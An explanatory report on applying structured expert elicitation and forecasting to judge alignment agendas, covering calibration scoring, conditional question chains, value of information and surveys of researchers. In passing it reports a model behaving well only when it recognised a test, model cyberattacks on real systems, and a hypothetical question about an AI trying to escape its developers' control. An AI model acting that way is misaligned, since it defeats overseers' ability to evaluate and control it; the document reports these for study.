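# Structured expert elicitation for judging whether AI alignment agendas can succeed

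## What is structured expert elicitation, and why use it on alignment plans?

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for choosing experts, asking them for probabilities or numerical ranges, and combining their answers. Engineers, health agencies and volcanologists use it when a decision cannot wait for the data that would settle it. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), it is the standard way to quantify uncertainty when data are scarce, the questions concern the future, or a system is too complex to model from first principles. AI laboratories, funders and governments now face all three conditions in deciding which plans for aligning advanced AI deserve their money and staff.

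### Alignment and its agendas

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The problem arises because developers adjust billions of numbers inside a modern AI model until its outputs score well on training tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The resulting model may behave well for reasons they never intended. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines alignment slightly more broadly, to include avoiding harmful side effects and keeping the system under human oversight.

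An alignment agenda is a research programme with a stated route to that goal. Arb Research, which reviews the field every year, has catalogued dozens of them and gives most a "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer. Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the catalogue is useful for finding agendas but not for judging how good they are.

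Much alignment research falls under four agendas. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing internally, so they can find deception or hidden goals that its outputs don't reveal. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. One approach is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, on the assumption that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Automated alignment research means handing much of the research to AI systems, in the hope that their help comes early enough. Theoretical researchers look for mathematical reasons to expect safety, such as a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data grow.

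### Who chooses, and on what evidence

Governments choose between these agendas when they fund research. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available in total. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment. The applications were hard to compare because they came from fields as different as economics and learning theory, and could address different problems. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invited both work on stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and work on designing systems that never attempt them.

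Philanthropists choose too, sometimes quickly. Resolution, a new non-profit devoted to theory and automated research, reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (July 2026) that six weeks passed between its first conversation with the funder and the confirmed grant. Inside the laboratories the choice is mostly about how people use their time, and two interpretability teams had to make it before they could know which research would help. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems with a more direct bearing on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar turn at Anthropic, away from a full account of how models work and towards research likely to help safety immediately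 or within 6 to 18 months.

Experiments can inform these choices but can't settle them, because the agendas are meant for models that don't exist yet and so can't be tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply), has moved such tests down to second place among its research priorities. It wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. These views are compatible because, as the founders of Resolution describe the problem, researchers observe good behaviour in situations they control, such as training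 and testing, but need it to carry over to situations they can't easily control, such as long tasks out in the world.

Nobody has yet aligned a system that surpasses people in every domain, so no alignment agenda has a track record to judge it by. The people closest to the work are also uncertain. Resolution's founders wrote that they knew of no single approach of the kinds they pursue that was highly likely to succeed, which is why they are backing several. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it wrote that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

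Expert judgement already determines which projects get funded. Elicitation would change how people record that judgement and whether anyone checks it. It would also put different kinds of proposals on one scale, since a probability of success means the same thing for an economist's project as for an interpretability team's.

### How elicitation differs from a survey or a panel statement

Suppose most of the several hundred researchers in a survey say interpretability is promising. They may mean quite different things by "promising", and the organisers don't know which of them are good at judging it. If a panel drafts a consensus statement instead, its members negotiate the wording until everyone can sign, and the text may omit the disagreement a funder most needs to see.

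Elicitation starts with a question precise enough that someone could later determine the right answer. Experts answer in numbers. For an event, they give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The outer two enclose a 90% range. The organisers also test the experts with questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or soon will. Finally, a recorded rule combines the separate answers into one, a step statisticians call pooling. Equal weighting counts every expert's answer equally, while performance weighting gives more weight to experts who did better on the test.

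Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, observe that only a small minority of practitioners check their experts against data. Their own figures suggest that this is a mistake, because people can know a subject well and still misjudge how much they know about it. In 33 professionally contracted studies, with more than 300 established experts in fields from public health to aviation, fewer than a third of the experts gave ranges that fitted the true answers well enough to pass a conventional statistical test.

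Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, distinguish three aims of structured expert elicitation. A census aims to represent the range of opinion in a community. They quote guidance for American nuclear regulators under which a lone dissenter on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, if the view is that rare in the wider field. Political consensus gives each interest group its share of the panel. In rational consensus, the participants commit to a method before they see its result. They don't have to adopt the result as a personal belief, but anyone who rejects it afterwards has to show that the method broke a rule of scientific procedure.

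This difference matters in practice for alignment because some researchers hold minority views, including the view that no current agenda will work. A census gives such a view little weight because few people hold it. Performance weighting could give it more weight or even less, depending on how well its holders did on the test.

### Calibration and informativeness

Weather forecasting shows what the test measures. If it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, because they are the same every day.

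A second forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 20 of the mornings and 15% on the other 80. Rain falls on 18 of the 20 and on 12 of the 80. He is also calibrated, and his forecasts are informative because they separate wet days from dry ones. A third gives a 99% chance of rain on 20 mornings, and it rains on only 12 of them. She sounds the best informed of the three, but her overconfidence will mislead anyone who relies on her.

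A forecaster who says tomorrow's high will be between −20°C and 45°C will almost never be wrong, but the range is too wide to be useful. The best-known method of testing experts, developed by the American mathematician Roger Cooke, therefore uses two scores. Statistical accuracy is the p-value of the hypothesis that an expert's ranges are calibrated, or roughly how often a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score measures how narrow the ranges are compared with a flat background distribution. Accuracy dominates the combined score, so an expert cannot make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

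### From reactor safety to AI risk

The Delphi method is the oldest formal elicitation procedure still in wide use. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. Experts answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers, and answer again, often for several rounds. This is meant to help them learn from each other's reasons without deferring to whoever is most senior. A Delphi study doesn't have to test the experts.

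The next step came in nuclear power, where serious reactor accidents were too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from the records. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used expert judgement in its study of reactor safety and, unusually, documented the process and opened it to scientific review. Colson and Cooke call this the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement. The experts' estimates differed widely, so the regulator had to decide whose numbers to use. In 1988 Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts against known data, and his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) set out the full method, known as the classical model because its scoring resembles classical hypothesis testing.

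By 2006, Cooke and Goossens had counted 45 expert panels, with 521 experts and some 67,000 judgements. Studies of volcanoes and dams accounted for 231 of the experts. Scientists on Montserrat used the method through years of eruptions, and the World Health Organization used it to estimate how much food contributes to various diseases. In 2013, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used it to estimate how much the ice sheets will contribute to future sea-level rise. This case is the closest to alignment because the outcome is decades away and nobody can run the experiment, although glaciologists have long records of ice to reason from.

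Researchers have only recently begun using structured expert elicitation on AI, mostly to estimate risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi procedure, in which each expert gives a best guess and a range, to estimate how much language models would add to particular risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that experts are scarce, that few know both AI development and the field at risk, and that the procedures cost a lot. The same worries apply to alignment, a small field whose experts often work on the agendas they would have to judge. No published study appears to have assessed alignment agendas with an elicitation that tests its experts and weights their judgments by the results.

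### Target questions and seed questions

A target question is one that the exercise is meant to answer and whose true answer is not yet known. For scalable oversight, it might be: "If developers mainly use scalable oversight to train the first AI system that outperforms human experts at nearly all research, what is the probability that the system makes no attempt to escape their control in its first year of use?"

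A seed question, also called a calibration question, tests the experts. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. In one experiment, AI agents used the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Suppose another team has repeated the experiment on a newer model but has not yet published the result. The organisers could ask, "In what percentage of 100 investigations did the agents correctly identify the planted misbehaviour?" Each expert gives the usual three values, and the organisers compare them with the unpublished result. A question about the year a famous paper appeared would be unsuitable, because performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance on questions from an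 expert's own field, as Colson and Cooke report.

Organisers might recruit superforecasters as well as alignment researchers. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on short-range questions. If two experts differ widely on the target question, the organisers can also look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger dispute. They can then estimate its value of information, meaning how far learning the answer is expected to shift a forecast. A funder might find this more useful than the pooled probability, because it helps them choose which experiment to fund next.

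It is unclear whether alignment is a suitable subject for structured expert elicitation. Cooke and Goossens say that a question suits expert judgement when relevant theories and measurements exist but the quantity itself can't practically be measured. This excludes the speed of light, which can be measured, and the inclinations of a god, for which there are no relevant theories or measurements. Their main example of a suitable question is how toxic a substance is to humans, where scientists have results from other species. For alignment, experiments on today's models might serve the same purpose as those animal tests. But Colson and Cooke cite the risk analyst Granger Morgan's warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, and the success of an alignment agenda depends partly on whether laboratories use it.

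The method therefore depends on seed questions close enough to the target that a funder would trust one expert over another based on how well they answered them. Where no such questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up on rational consensus and settling for one of the other aims, which for alignment would most likely mean a careful survey.

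## What would it mean for an alignment agenda to succeed?

Before organisers ask experts how likely an agenda is to succeed, they have to define success. A researcher might say interpretability has succeeded if it produces a tool that reliably finds hidden goals in today's models, while a government might say it has succeeded only if the risk of an AI disaster falls. The two could agree on every fact about the research and still give very different probabilities of success.

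"Will this agenda work?" is at least five questions:

- Does the research reach its own technical goal?
- Does the result hold for systems much stronger than the ones researchers tested it on?
- Is it ready before anyone builds those systems?
- Do the developers who build them use it?
- Does it lower risk beyond what would have happened anyway?

The answers to these questions can differ. Theorists could prove a training method safe and then find that the proof doesn't cover any kind of model that developers build. Debate could work and still go unused because it slows down a developer who is racing competitors. The fifth question is the hardest because it needs a comparison with a future that didn't happen. If another team would have built an equally good tool a year later, the funding made the tool available one year sooner. That year may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what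 developers build during it.

### One agenda as a chain of questions

Suppose a funder is considering an interpretability agenda for detecting hidden harmful goals from a model's internal activity. The grant would cover 50 researchers and $100 million of computing until the end of 2028. The table turns the first four questions into forecasts that someone could later check. All the probabilities are invented.

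| Question | Assuming that | What counts as yes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical goal | the funder pays in full | By 31 December 2028, the tool finds the hidden goal in at least 95% of test models where an independent team planted one, and raises a false alarm on at most 1% of ordinary models | 50% |
| Stronger systems | the tool reached its technical goal | The tool meets the same thresholds on the first model that outperforms human experts at nearly all research | 40% |
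| Readiness | the tool works on that model | Testers finish checking it before the developer puts the model to use | 60% |
| Adoption | the tool is ready in time | For the next year, every developer with a model this capable runs the tool first and holds back any model it flags | 50% |

Each probability is conditional on a yes to every question above it, so the organisers can multiply the four to get the chance that every answer is yes: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

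The fifth question needs two estimates of the chance of an AI disaster, one after four yeses and one for the same circumstances had the funder spent nothing. If experts put these at 4% and 9%, the grant removes five percentage points of risk in 6% of cases, or 0.3 percentage points on average. Both estimates should assume the same circumstances because a detection tool is more likely to work if AI systems turn out to be easy to align, and in that case the risk would have been fairly low without it. A funder who used the average risk across all cases as the baseline would credit the agenda with a reduction in risk that was partly due to alignment being easy. The calculation also leaves out partial success, such as a tool that only one developer adopts, so organisers who think that valuable would have to ask about it separately.

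Leaving the conditions out of a question can lead to double counting. An expert who accepts the table's figures, when asked whether the tool will work on the much stronger model, should answer 20%, because that figure already includes the chance that the tool works at all. Multiplying it by the 50% for the technical goal would count that goal twice and halve the result. Long chains can also make the estimate too low. If caution keeps experts at or below 80% on every step, a chain of ten steps can't come out above 11%, however good the agenda is.

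The separate answers are often more useful than their product. One expert might answer 20%, 50%, 80% and 75%, while another answers 80%, 75%, 50% and 20%. Both sets of answers multiply to 6%. But the first expert thinks the research will probably fail, which is a reason to look for better research ideas. The second thinks the tool will probably work but developers probably won't use it, which is a reason to spend money on getting developers to commit.

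### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment plan shows why the question should specify an agenda's resources. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, described the plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and about half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that computing power.

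Whether OpenAI's Superalignment plan counts as a failure depends on the criteria chosen by whoever wrote the question. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, was set to resolve "no" if OpenAI dissolved the team before a breakthrough, and it did so on 17 May 2024. Traders who expected OpenAI to break up the team therefore did as well as traders who thought the plan was technically hopeless. The market's author also listed examples of qualifying breakthroughs, including a detailed account of how the language model GPT-3 does addition, but the list did not include the automated researcher that the team planned to build.

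Other forecasters predict what OpenAI will say. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, NMorrison's (2023) *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* has a deadline of 30 June 2027. By June 2026, the forecast was 1%, from 218 forecasters. Two small markets on Manifold extend further ahead. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* a superintelligence, which covers statements after 2027, stood at 23%. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* one, which covers statements before 2030, stood at 21%. These prices imply at least a 56% chance that OpenAI makes neither statement in time, in which case neither market's outcome would indicate whether OpenAI had solved the problem.

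A question closer to the plan would have been: "If the team receives its 20%, will it build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher by July 2027?" According to Fortune, the team never received the 20%, so the organisers would have had to cancel the question and score nobody. That seems right, because the team's failure to reach its goal is only weak evidence about whether automated alignment research can work. Nobody tried the plan with the resources it called for. Others, including Resolution, have continued to pursue the idea. Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI but lists Leike among Anthropic's safety researchers.

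Developers can set goals that are much easier to score. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a February 2026 goal for an automated method of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or beat everything found by the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" in advance and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. The goal has a date, a threshold and a comparison group. But Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and it gave its confidence in words, not as a number. The goal also covers only the first of the five questions, and for a safeguard against misuse rather than for alignment.

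### When researchers change the goal

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic raise a different difficulty. They moved away from their original goal though no deadline had passed, which could count as failure, partial success or a new goal.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that they were disappointed with progress towards reverse-engineering models, which still seemed far off, though they couldn't rule it out. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to split a model's internal activity into separate concepts. They kept making the split more accurate but couldn't say how accurate it had to be to be useful. They learned more from a practical test. They had predicted that a classifier built from these concepts would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. They also reported "genuine partial progress", including the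 discovery that models sometimes plan ahead internally. The podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, the team's leader, by reporting Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

Anthropic's reasons had more to do with demand. Lindsey wrote that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. The company also needed to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems. A team might change course for these reasons even if its original research were going well.

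Some researchers think the original goal is still possible. Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretability researchers had misread the evidence that made models look hopelessly tangled. In one well-known image model, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, they could make sense of 99–100% of them. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this view a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons is still far from explaining what a whole model will do. But the result is a reason not to record the original goal as impossible.

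The clearest way to score this is to treat the old and new goals as two agendas, as Arb Research already does. Its *Reverse engineering* entry estimates that the equivalent of 100–200 full-time researchers work on explaining models fully, and its *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability separately, with 30–60. A forecast that the first agenda would reach full understanding by the end of 2026 would have been wrong, while a forecast with no date would still be open. The two teams knew the work well, so their departure is evidence against the first agenda, but they might have left because something else had become more urgent. The second agenda is new and should start with its own deadlines.

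Partial success on the old goal is harder to value. Arb classes reverse engineering as aimed at the worst case, meaning that it should work even on a model that is trying to hide something. Explaining 90% of such a model may be worth much less than 90% of the value of explaining all of it, because a hidden goal could be in the remaining 10%. But explaining 90% might be enough to find out why a model misbehaved on a particular occasion.

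Researchers also disagree about how to measure progress. Smith and colleagues want to judge all interpretability by its results on practical tasks. A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that under this measure the work that survives will be whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Smith and colleagues would reply that a task can itself test understanding. In one exercise they cite, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and a second group tried to find it without being told what it was. This is a good answer for goals that someone planted, but it is less convincing for goals that arise by themselves in training, because nobody knows the right answer to check the findings against.

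### Which answers would change a forecast?

A funder who can't wait for the whole chain to play out needs to know which earlier result would be most informative. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find questions about such results, and McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Conditional Trees* on the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events before then would most change their estimates. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers.

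Eight superforecasters then judged all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. After this screening, they spent longer on 13 questions, two of which came from forecasting platforms. Eleven experts who were worried about AI risk each answered three or six of the 13, chosen at random. Everyone estimated the probability of the event in the question and the probability of extinction if that event happened.

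From these numbers the researchers calculated each question's value of information. Write U for extinction and C for the event that might change someone's mind. The value of information is

P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability has moved from another. A question scores well if its answer would move the forecast a long way and the forecaster thinks that answer reasonably likely. The maximum possible score is what the forecaster would gain from learning U itself, −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)). The researchers reported each score as a percentage of this maximum, which is roughly the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove.

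For example, one superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things like voting, travel or their bank accounts. If that happened, the forecaster's estimate for extinction would rise to 10%. The value of information is about 0.0020, which is 25% of the maximum of about 0.0079. The average for all eight superforecasters was 3.55%, and most of that came from this one person.

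The same calculation works for an agenda. In the invented chain, learning whether the tool reaches its technical goal would remove about 19% of the uncertainty over whether all four answers will be yes.

The two groups differed most on alignment. One question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person in all areas). It scored 14.71% of the maximum with the concerned experts, the highest of any question they rated, and 0.37% with the sceptical superforecasters. A question from the forecasting platforms about whether Superalignment would succeed scored 0.28% with the superforecasters.

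Only six experts and eight superforecasters answered the question about aligned AGI. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the contrast was noise, and within each group none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. The 14.71% is an average of six individual scores. Putting the experts' average answers into the formula instead gives only about 5%, so one or two strong opinions probably pulled the figure up. The study also can't separate the effect of expertise from that of worry, because every expert in it was concerned about AI risk and every superforecaster was sceptical. The superforecasters had already argued the matter at length with concerned experts in an earlier adversarial collaboration.

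The wording may explain part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. "No aligned AGI by 2070" would be true if developers had built only misaligned AGI or no AGI at all. The experts thought this outcome would raise the risk of extinction by half. The superforecasters thought it would lower the risk by a fifth, perhaps because they took it as a sign that AGI hadn't arrived. A better question would be "If AGI exists by 2070, is any of it aligned?"

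A high value of information also doesn't mean that causing the event would change the risk. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with a "warning shot" (an early incident that reveals the danger) as without one. He pointed out that such an incident might also reduce the risk by pushing governments to act. The experts may have treated it as a sign that AI was dangerous. Similarly, an interpretability breakthrough might make everyone more optimistic because it showed that models were easy to understand, even if the tool prevented nothing. The fifth question, about what the agenda changes, therefore needs its own estimate.

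Conditional questions are hard even for skilled forecasters. At first, the superforecasters often gave a higher probability to extinction and the event both happening than to extinction happening at all. The survey software flagged these answers and prompted them to revise. An exercise on alignment agendas would need the same check, and probably some practice beforehand.

### Letting a later poll of experts decide

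Nobody has an instrument that measures whether a system is aligned, so forecasting organisations often plan to settle their questions by asking experts later. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) asks forecasters to predict how many of the surveyed experts will think that the alignment techniques of the time are sufficient. Several of the 75 questions in the conditional trees study work similarly. One would resolve yes only if a majority of the leaders of Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation, agreed in 2035 that interpretability had done as well as the top tenth of outcomes they expected in 2022.

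There is a good case for this. The later experts will have seen years of results that today's forecasters can only guess at. They can also weigh evidence that no one thought to write into the rules, which would have helped with Superalignment. The question also gets an answer on a known date.

Expert elicitation measures opinion, though, and a whole field can be wrong for the same reason. Smith and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic in which the rate of misaligned behaviour in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it spotted one. When interpretability researchers partly suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Experts polled on the first result alone might well have called the model aligned, and a more capable model could fool them for longer.

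The choice of experts also matters, because people who think alignment is nearly solved may leave the field for other work, and people who think it is hopeless may never join. Some experts would also be judging their own work. The study also asks leaders of alignment organisations how much their organisations' research and that of independent researchers has reduced the chance of unaligned AI. This is one of the few attempts to make the fifth question answerable, but these leaders have obvious reasons to overestimate this effect.

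The Metaculus forecasts are also unstable. The median was 29.8% in March 2025, 40.6% in September and 19.8% by June 2026, although only two more people had joined since September. With 37 forecasters, the median can move a lot when a few people change their minds. It is also hard to tell whether the forecasters expect the techniques to get worse or the experts to become more pessimistic.

In an elicitation exercise, these problems would be worse if the same people made the forecasts and later voted on the outcome, since an expert could make their own forecast come true by voting for it. Organisers could reduce the problem by fixing the rule for choosing the voting panel in advance, excluding the forecasters and including some members whose careers don't depend on the agenda. They could also limit the vote to questions that other evidence can't settle. Test results can settle whether a tool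 reached its technical goal, and developers' records can show whether they used it. A panel is most useful for judging whether the result will hold for stronger systems and whether it made a difference. If the panel votes before those systems exist, its verdict on whether the result will hold is still a forecast, and the organisers should label it as one.

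## What have alignment researchers said when asked?

In several surveys, alignment researchers have said which kinds of research they find promising and whether they think the field is on course. No published survey appears to include a question about the probability that a particular agenda will succeed.

Larger surveys cover AI researchers in general. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would follow its instructions to the letter and miss what people meant. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers might help a government decide whether to fund alignment at all,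 but they don't help it choose between plans.

### Evaluations and interpretability over theory

In spring 2024, about 125 people who described themselves as alignment researchers took a survey by AE Studio, a company with its own alignment programme. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) say they recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, a forum popular in the field, and offered to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. Still, 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The employers that respondents chose to name included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but not Google DeepMind.

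Respondents rated evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and interpretability as the most promising directions, followed by attempts to fix today's kind of model, for example by removing deception. They were less keen on getting AI to solve alignment, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was then trying to do, and least keen on theory. They also rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most did not agree that alignment research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

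Other groups of experts have shown similar preferences. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found the most enthusiasm for interpretability, evaluations and governance research. McLean chose them partly for their seniority and variety of opinion, and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose members hold some of the field's most pessimistic views, was available. For *Expert Survey*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of safety and security research. Nine of the top 15 areas involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom.

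This agreement doesn't mean that evaluations and interpretability are the most likely routes to aligned AI. An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous, but someone still has to make it safe, so a researcher could rate evaluations highest and, without contradiction, expect every alignment agenda to fail. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour these two directions because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. Berg and colleagues have a stake in this explanation, since AE Studio pursues neglected approaches that would mostly fall into the unpopular theory group. But the data fit their explanation as well as they fit the idea that the favoured research works better.

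The ratings are also too vague to score. Within two years of AE Studio's survey, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both turned away from trying to explain models completely and toward more practical work. Someone who called interpretability promising in 2024 might have meant either, so we can't tell whether they were right.

The pessimism of 2024 may be out of date too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes researchers who have since become more hopeful. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of McLean's interviewees, quit his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. These are two people's opinions, and nobody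 seems to have asked a comparable group AE Studio's question since.

### Predicting colleagues' opinions

AE Studio's respondents answered the questions about research twice, first for themselves and then as they thought the alignment community would answer. They predicted the community's ratings of each research direction very accurately, and Berg and colleagues concluded that researchers were "well-calibrated" about the field's priorities.

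The respondents predicted each other's opinions and gave no probabilities, so this isn't calibration in the forecaster's sense, which compares stated probabilities with how often events happen. If every researcher wrongly believed that interpretability would work, they could all predict the survey's result perfectly.

Berg and colleagues compared the spread of respondents' predictions about their colleagues' ratings with the spread of actual ratings. The two could match even if respondents didn't know what their colleagues think. Suppose that 60 out of 100 respondents rate theory at 2 out of 5 and the other 40 rate it at 4. If they all assume that everyone else agrees with them, 60 will predict a 2 and 40 will predict a 4, so the two spreads will match exactly.

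The real respondents can't have done this on every question, because some of their predictions were badly wrong. They thought their colleagues expected AGI within five years, when most didn't. They also thought the community saw alignment research as incompatible with making AI more capable, when most respondents disagreed. They may have done better on research directions because anyone can see where people work and what funders pay for.

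The statement about AGI at least concerns an event, and by spring 2029 everyone will know whether it happened. But the organisers still couldn't score the answers properly, because "somewhat disagree" might mean a 10% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another.

### What would $10 million buy?

O'Brien and colleagues asked something closer to the question a funder faces. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, from interpretability to protecting the files that contain a model, and invited 515 researchers, starting with those who were first author on important papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area, making 546 assessments in total, or about ten per person and five per area.

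Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for the two statements to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The table gives some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets.

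| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
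| Detecting and addressing hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.9 |

The top place depends on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If one of the four tractability ratings had been a point lower, the area's promise would have fallen to 20.0 and it would have come third. Areas with few raters are also more likely to come first or last by luck, because small groups produce extreme averages more often. Three people are much more likely than 16 to all answer 5, for example. O'Brien and colleagues left out the 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question and advise readers to treat the remaining results as directional.

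Each area also had a different set of judges. The organisers sensibly asked people to rate only what they knew well, so specialists in weapons testing scored weapons testing and interpretability researchers scored interpretability. An area could rank higher simply because its specialists are more enthusiastic or give fives more readily. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own research. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions.

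Asking about $10 million over two years makes long programmes look worse. Imagine a theorist who thinks her agenda needs eight years and $80 million, and would then have a 30% chance of largely solving alignment. She may consider it the best investment in the field, but she should still disagree that $10 million over two years would bring measurable advances. A team that wants to build a better test for deception can readily agree, because it could finish the test in that time.

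The last two rows of the table may show this effect. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its ordinary answers would hide it. Iterated distillation and amplification is a form of scalable oversight in which people use AI assistants to train a better assistant, which they then use to train the next. Raters thought both were important but were close to neutral on whether the money would help. If they had rated eliciting latent knowledge as tractable as monitoring agents, it would have scored 17.9 and ranked eleventh.

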